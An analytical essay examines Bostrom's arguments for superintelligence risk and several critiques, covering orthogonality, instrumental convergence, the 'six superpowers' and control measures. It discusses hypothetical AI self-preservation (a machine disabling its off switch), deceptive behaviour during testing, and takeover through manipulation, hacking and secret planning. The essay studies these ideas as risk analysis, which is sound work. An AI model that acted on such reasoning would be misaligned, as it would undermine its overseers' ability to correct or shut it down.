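Bostrom described intelligence and goals as "orthogonal axes" of a graph on which each point is a possible agent, which puts intelligence on a single scale. But by intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and we can state his orthogonality thesis about those skills without the graph. A chess program searches for the moves most likely to win. If a programmer reverses how it values positions, it will search just as thoroughly for moves likely to lose. The program's skill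 at searching doesn't determine what it searches for, and we can see this without measuring its intelligence.

Bostrom also considered a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, which Parfit thought irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still plan very well, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom argued similarly that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning yet lack the faculty for understanding them.

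The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend it as a claim about possibility and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom did add that a machine that cares only about pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which the thesis doesn't support.

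### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

The philosophers Müller and Cannon object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. They think the premise that superintelligent AI may arrive and escape human control requires general intelligence, while the other premise, the orthogonality thesis, requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given ends. If they are right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

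*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) identifies three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book: ability across most human cognitive tasks (page 22), a single quantity (pages 70 and 76), and skill at prediction and planning (page 107). According to the post, a full set of strategic abilities is likely only in the first sense, rapid self-improvement only in the second, and an absurd goal only in the third. The post argues that an agent skilled at pondering moral dilemmas, interpreting poetry and examining its own desires would be very unlikely to keep wanting only paperclips.

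A commenter replied that some of the most famous intellectuals have made "bizarre or dangerous errors in moral reasoning", and that people with great social skill and a deep grasp of literature have had terrible desires. This is a good reply. People start with fairly similar desires and still don't come to agree through reflection, so there is little reason to expect reflection to lead a machine to our values.

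Naming the abilities removes the ambiguity. Suppose the argument is about a machine that is much better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. The first premise is that these three abilities would let it escape control, and the second is that they could serve a harmful goal. The second is plausible, since a fraudster can understand what his victims want without wanting it for them. Whether the first is true depends on people's defences. Müller and Cannon accept something close to this version. They think AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, although they don't attribute that risk to superintelligence.

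### Resources and shutdown

Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. He lists five: continuing to exist, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It calculates a million a day and could run for 1,000 days, but there is a 50% chance that its owners will switch it off after 100. If it does nothing, it will calculate an average of 550 million digits. If it spends the first day disabling the switch, it will calculate 999 million. But if a failed attempt would make the owners switch it off at once, trying raises the expected number of digits only if the chance of success is above about 55%.

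To have a reason to protect itself, the machine in this example only has to understand that its owners can switch it off, how that would affect its total, and how likely it is to stop them. It has no desire to survive for its own sake. Deep Blue understood none of this, so its strength at chess gave it no reason to protect itself. Bostrom says the thesis applies to agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence", but the intelligence that matters here is skill at this kind of planning.

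A modest goal may not make a machine harmless. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to check the count again and again, as long as this didn't set back any of its goals.

Bostrom also gives reasons why an agent might not seek more intelligence, preserve its goals or acquire resources. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable advisers might likewise have little use for more intelligence, and one that needs others to trust its promises might deliberately change its goals. If rivals already hold all the resources within reach, a latecomer may find no resources worth pursuing. So the thesis describes a tendency, and its strength in a particular machine depends on the machine's goal and circumstances.

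### The six superpowers

Instead of an IQ score, Bostrom lists the six abilities he thinks would matter most to a machine trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), from the same online reading group as the earlier posts, summarizes them and their uses.

| Superpower | What a machine could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
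| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support, escaping control and getting people to do what it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the other methods |

One can assess each of these separately, but Bostrom credits a machine with a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world's civilization. This standard is relative, so if two companies had equally good hacking systems, neither system would have the hacking superpower, however easily it beat human hackers.

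Bostrom argues that a machine could use some superpowers to gain others. A system that can increase its own intelligence "can develop new cognitive modules and skills as needed", including empathy and political acumen. A machine that was brilliant at AI research but socially inept could therefore write itself a program for persuasion. Other superpowers might lead to new ones less directly. A rich machine could hire AI researchers, and a persuasive one could talk them into helping.

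In Bostrom's example of a takeover, researchers improve a machine until it can do most of that work itself. It then improves itself rapidly and may acquire all the superpowers it lacked. It plans in secret while pretending to be harmless, then acts openly once nobody can stop it. A machine that already had the right abilities could skip the self-improvement.

Some superpowers would be easier to gain in this way than others. A machine can test each version of a hacking program on its own computers, but it may need to test versions of a persuasion program on people, who take time to respond and might notice.

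### Winning, and having the means to win

To outmanoeuvre people in a particular contest, a machine must be better than they are at whatever that contest requires. The claim that it would win any intellectual contest people chose requires dominance, because otherwise they could look for one in which it was weak. For example, a machine that was brilliant at hacking but misjudged people might give itself away when its owners questioned it.

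Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether an agent has one depends on its situation, since a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it.

A machine could be dangerous without being superintelligent. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), uses the term "crucial capabilities" for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, and argues that they could appear anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. *Some conceptual highlights from Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if authorized to control a nuclear power's arsenal. It also explains that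 the skill an attacker would need in biological warfare depends on the strength of the world's defences, so there is no fixed level of ability at which the danger begins.

A participant in the reading group described a machine that could only trade shares but did it so well that it collected trillions of dollars for its owners. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets first, or make traders turn up in person and sign on paper. This is a fair reply for share trading, where the machine's success would be visible and people could change the rules. It would be less reassuring about a machine that was equally good at designing viruses.

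A machine could also be superintelligent without being able to overcome human opposition. One that was far better than any person at every intellectual task would meet both Good's definition and Bostrom's, even if it existed as a single copy on one computer, with no network connection, money or allies, and its owners could cut the power. It might persuade somebody to release it, but it might not get the chance. Similarly, a chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a good club player. Both definitions compare the machine with individual people, but it would have to overcome a great many people working together with all their resources.

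### Methods nobody foresees

Bostrom thinks people could predict that a superintelligence would seek resources but not how it would get them. It might even use "as-yet undiscovered physical phenomena". Most surprises require much less than new physics. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Sotala recalls that when AlphaGo, a program that could only play Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol, professionals watching the match considered some of its moves creative and novel.

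A system therefore only has to be better than people in one domain to surprise them in this way. Surprise alone isn't dangerous, since a beginner's moves can also be hard to predict. AlphaGo's moves were both hard to predict and good enough to win. If people can't list the ways a machine might attack, they can still limit its access, but they have to do so before they know which kinds of access matter.

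### Thinkism

Only the claim that a superintelligence could solve any problem requires unlimited intelligence, and even unlimited intelligence might not be enough, because some problems are beyond every computer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Kelly attributes a similar claim to believers in superintelligence, who he says expect a "super, near-infinite intelligence" to solve our major problems quickly. Bostrom made a more limited claim in a piece for Edge, where he said that a superintelligence could quickly develop all sorts of "theoretically possible technologies", which excludes anything that the laws of physics rule out.

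Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough data. Collecting more requires experiments, which can't be rushed because a cell's metabolism can't be sped up. He writes that even physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

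Kelly doesn't think simulations remove the problem, because a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only by leaving something out, and researchers have to check it against the real thing, which moves at its own pace. He still expects AI to speed up science considerably, partly by picking out the most promising experiments.

Kelly is right that thinking can't replace missing data, and this is a good reason not to expect a machine to cure ageing on its first day. He exaggerates when he says the physicists would learn nothing, since scientists sometimes find new results in old data. His argument affects hopes for superintelligence more than fears about it, because a machine doesn't have to understand ageing to break into a bank's computers.

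### Power and intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject the picture of species along a line of intelligence, but their main point is that power matters, rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have far better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a machine should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

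The computer scientist Ernest Davis had made a related point in his review of Bostrom's book, a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom argued that a small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase, before humans appeared, had no such effect. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. Davis was challenging the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. That assumption requires a measured quantity, because it compares the sizes of two gains.

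The rest of Bostrom's case does not need the assumption. In the abstract of his paper on the ethics of AI, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might become "unstoppably powerful" because of its intellectual superiority and the technologies it could develop. Most of his six superpowers are ways of gaining power, through money, weapons, stolen computers or human supporters. So he could accept that power is what matters and still think a superintelligence would gain it.

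Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will probably become more capable indefinitely, but they disagree with Bostrom about whether people can stop capable systems from gaining power. They recommend audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

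These tests work well against a machine that is merely too literal, but one that understood it was being tested could behave well until it had more access. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They point out that developers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals, but the essay doesn't establish that developers can interpret what they find well enough for this to suffice. It also leaves out military AI, where a failure could be especially serious.

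The comparison with AI-assisted people is also weak for tasks where people can add little to what the AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think few important tasks are like this, because speed rarely matters so much. Cyber defence may be one of the few, since an attack can spread in seconds. If people have to leave such a task entirely to AI, their safety depends on whether that AI has acceptable goals, which was the original question.

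### How far better prediction could go

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance causes most of the remaining errors. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise existing tests of persuasion because participants have too little to lose, such as a £20 bonus they are persuaded to give to charity.

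Sotala had considered a similar argument in 2016, that small errors grow as one looks further ahead, so beyond some point extra intelligence is of little use. He accepted that prediction has limits but doubted that people were near them. His main evidence came from a forecasting contest organised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, with questions such as whether Greece would remain in the European Union. A perfect score was 0, and answering 50% every time scored 0.5.

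| Forecasters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most participants, first year | 0.37 |
| Best participants ("superforecasters"), first year | 0.25 |
| Superforecasters, second year | 0.07 |

A person who always gave the right answer a probability of 57% would score about 0.37, and one who always gave it 81% would score about 0.07. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, though they had no special knowledge of most of the subjects.

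Sotala argues that machines could go further. People can usually handle only about three causes and six steps when they imagine how a situation will develop, while computer models can include thousands of variables. One superforecaster weighed several reasons why Saudi Arabia might or might not cut oil production and concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%." Sotala takes this as a sign that even the best forecasters don't combine their reasons systematically. The contest shows that most people were well short of the limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained teams, who may be much closer to it. Both views could be right if machines beat most people at forecasting but not the best teams.

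Sotala also answers the argument that knowledge requires slow interaction with the world. Experts need feedback, but they can get it from records. Chess players, for example, spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess a grandmaster's next move, then check whether they were right. Sotala thought a machine could master mathematics and software security in much the same way, though physics would probably need new experiments. Newer models' high scores on difficult mathematics tests suggest that he was right about mathematics.

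For social skills, he suggested that a machine could test its predictions on the vast amount of conversation recorded online. This would teach it a great deal about how people usually respond, but less about how a particular person would respond to something nobody had said before, which a manipulator would need to know.

Sotala concludes that a machine wouldn't need a complete plan for defeating humanity, just as chess experts win by responding to each position better than their opponents, without planning the whole game from the first move. He considers a takeover within days or weeks plausible because he found no practical minimum for the time it would take. This is weak support, since there may be a minimum he didn't find, and any plan that needed laboratories, factories or willing helpers would have to wait for them. The thinkism objection is therefore stronger against a sudden takeover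 than against a gradual one.

### The claims compared

The table gives the weakest notion of ability that each claim needs, and what else would have to be true.

| Claim | What it needs | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Great ability can go with almost any goal | Certain abilities: prediction and planning | Nothing, as a claim about what is possible |
| Many goals favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown | Certain abilities: planning that takes in the machine's own future | A goal that extends into the future, and a good enough chance of success |
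| A machine could use some superpowers to gain others | Certain abilities, such as AI research | Time, computers and, for some skills, people to practise on |
| A machine could outmanoeuvre people in a particular contest | Certain abilities: those the contest requires | Access and resources |
| A machine could outmanoeuvre people in any intellectual contest they chose | Dominance | A situation in which intellect decides the result |
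| People could not foresee a machine's methods | Certain abilities: superiority in the domain concerned | Nothing, but surprise is dangerous only if the methods work |
| Much more intelligence brings correspondingly more power | A measured quantity | A reliable link between intelligence and power, which Davis disputes |
| A superintelligence could solve any problem | An unlimited quantity | Unlimited data, and no problems that are impossible to solve |
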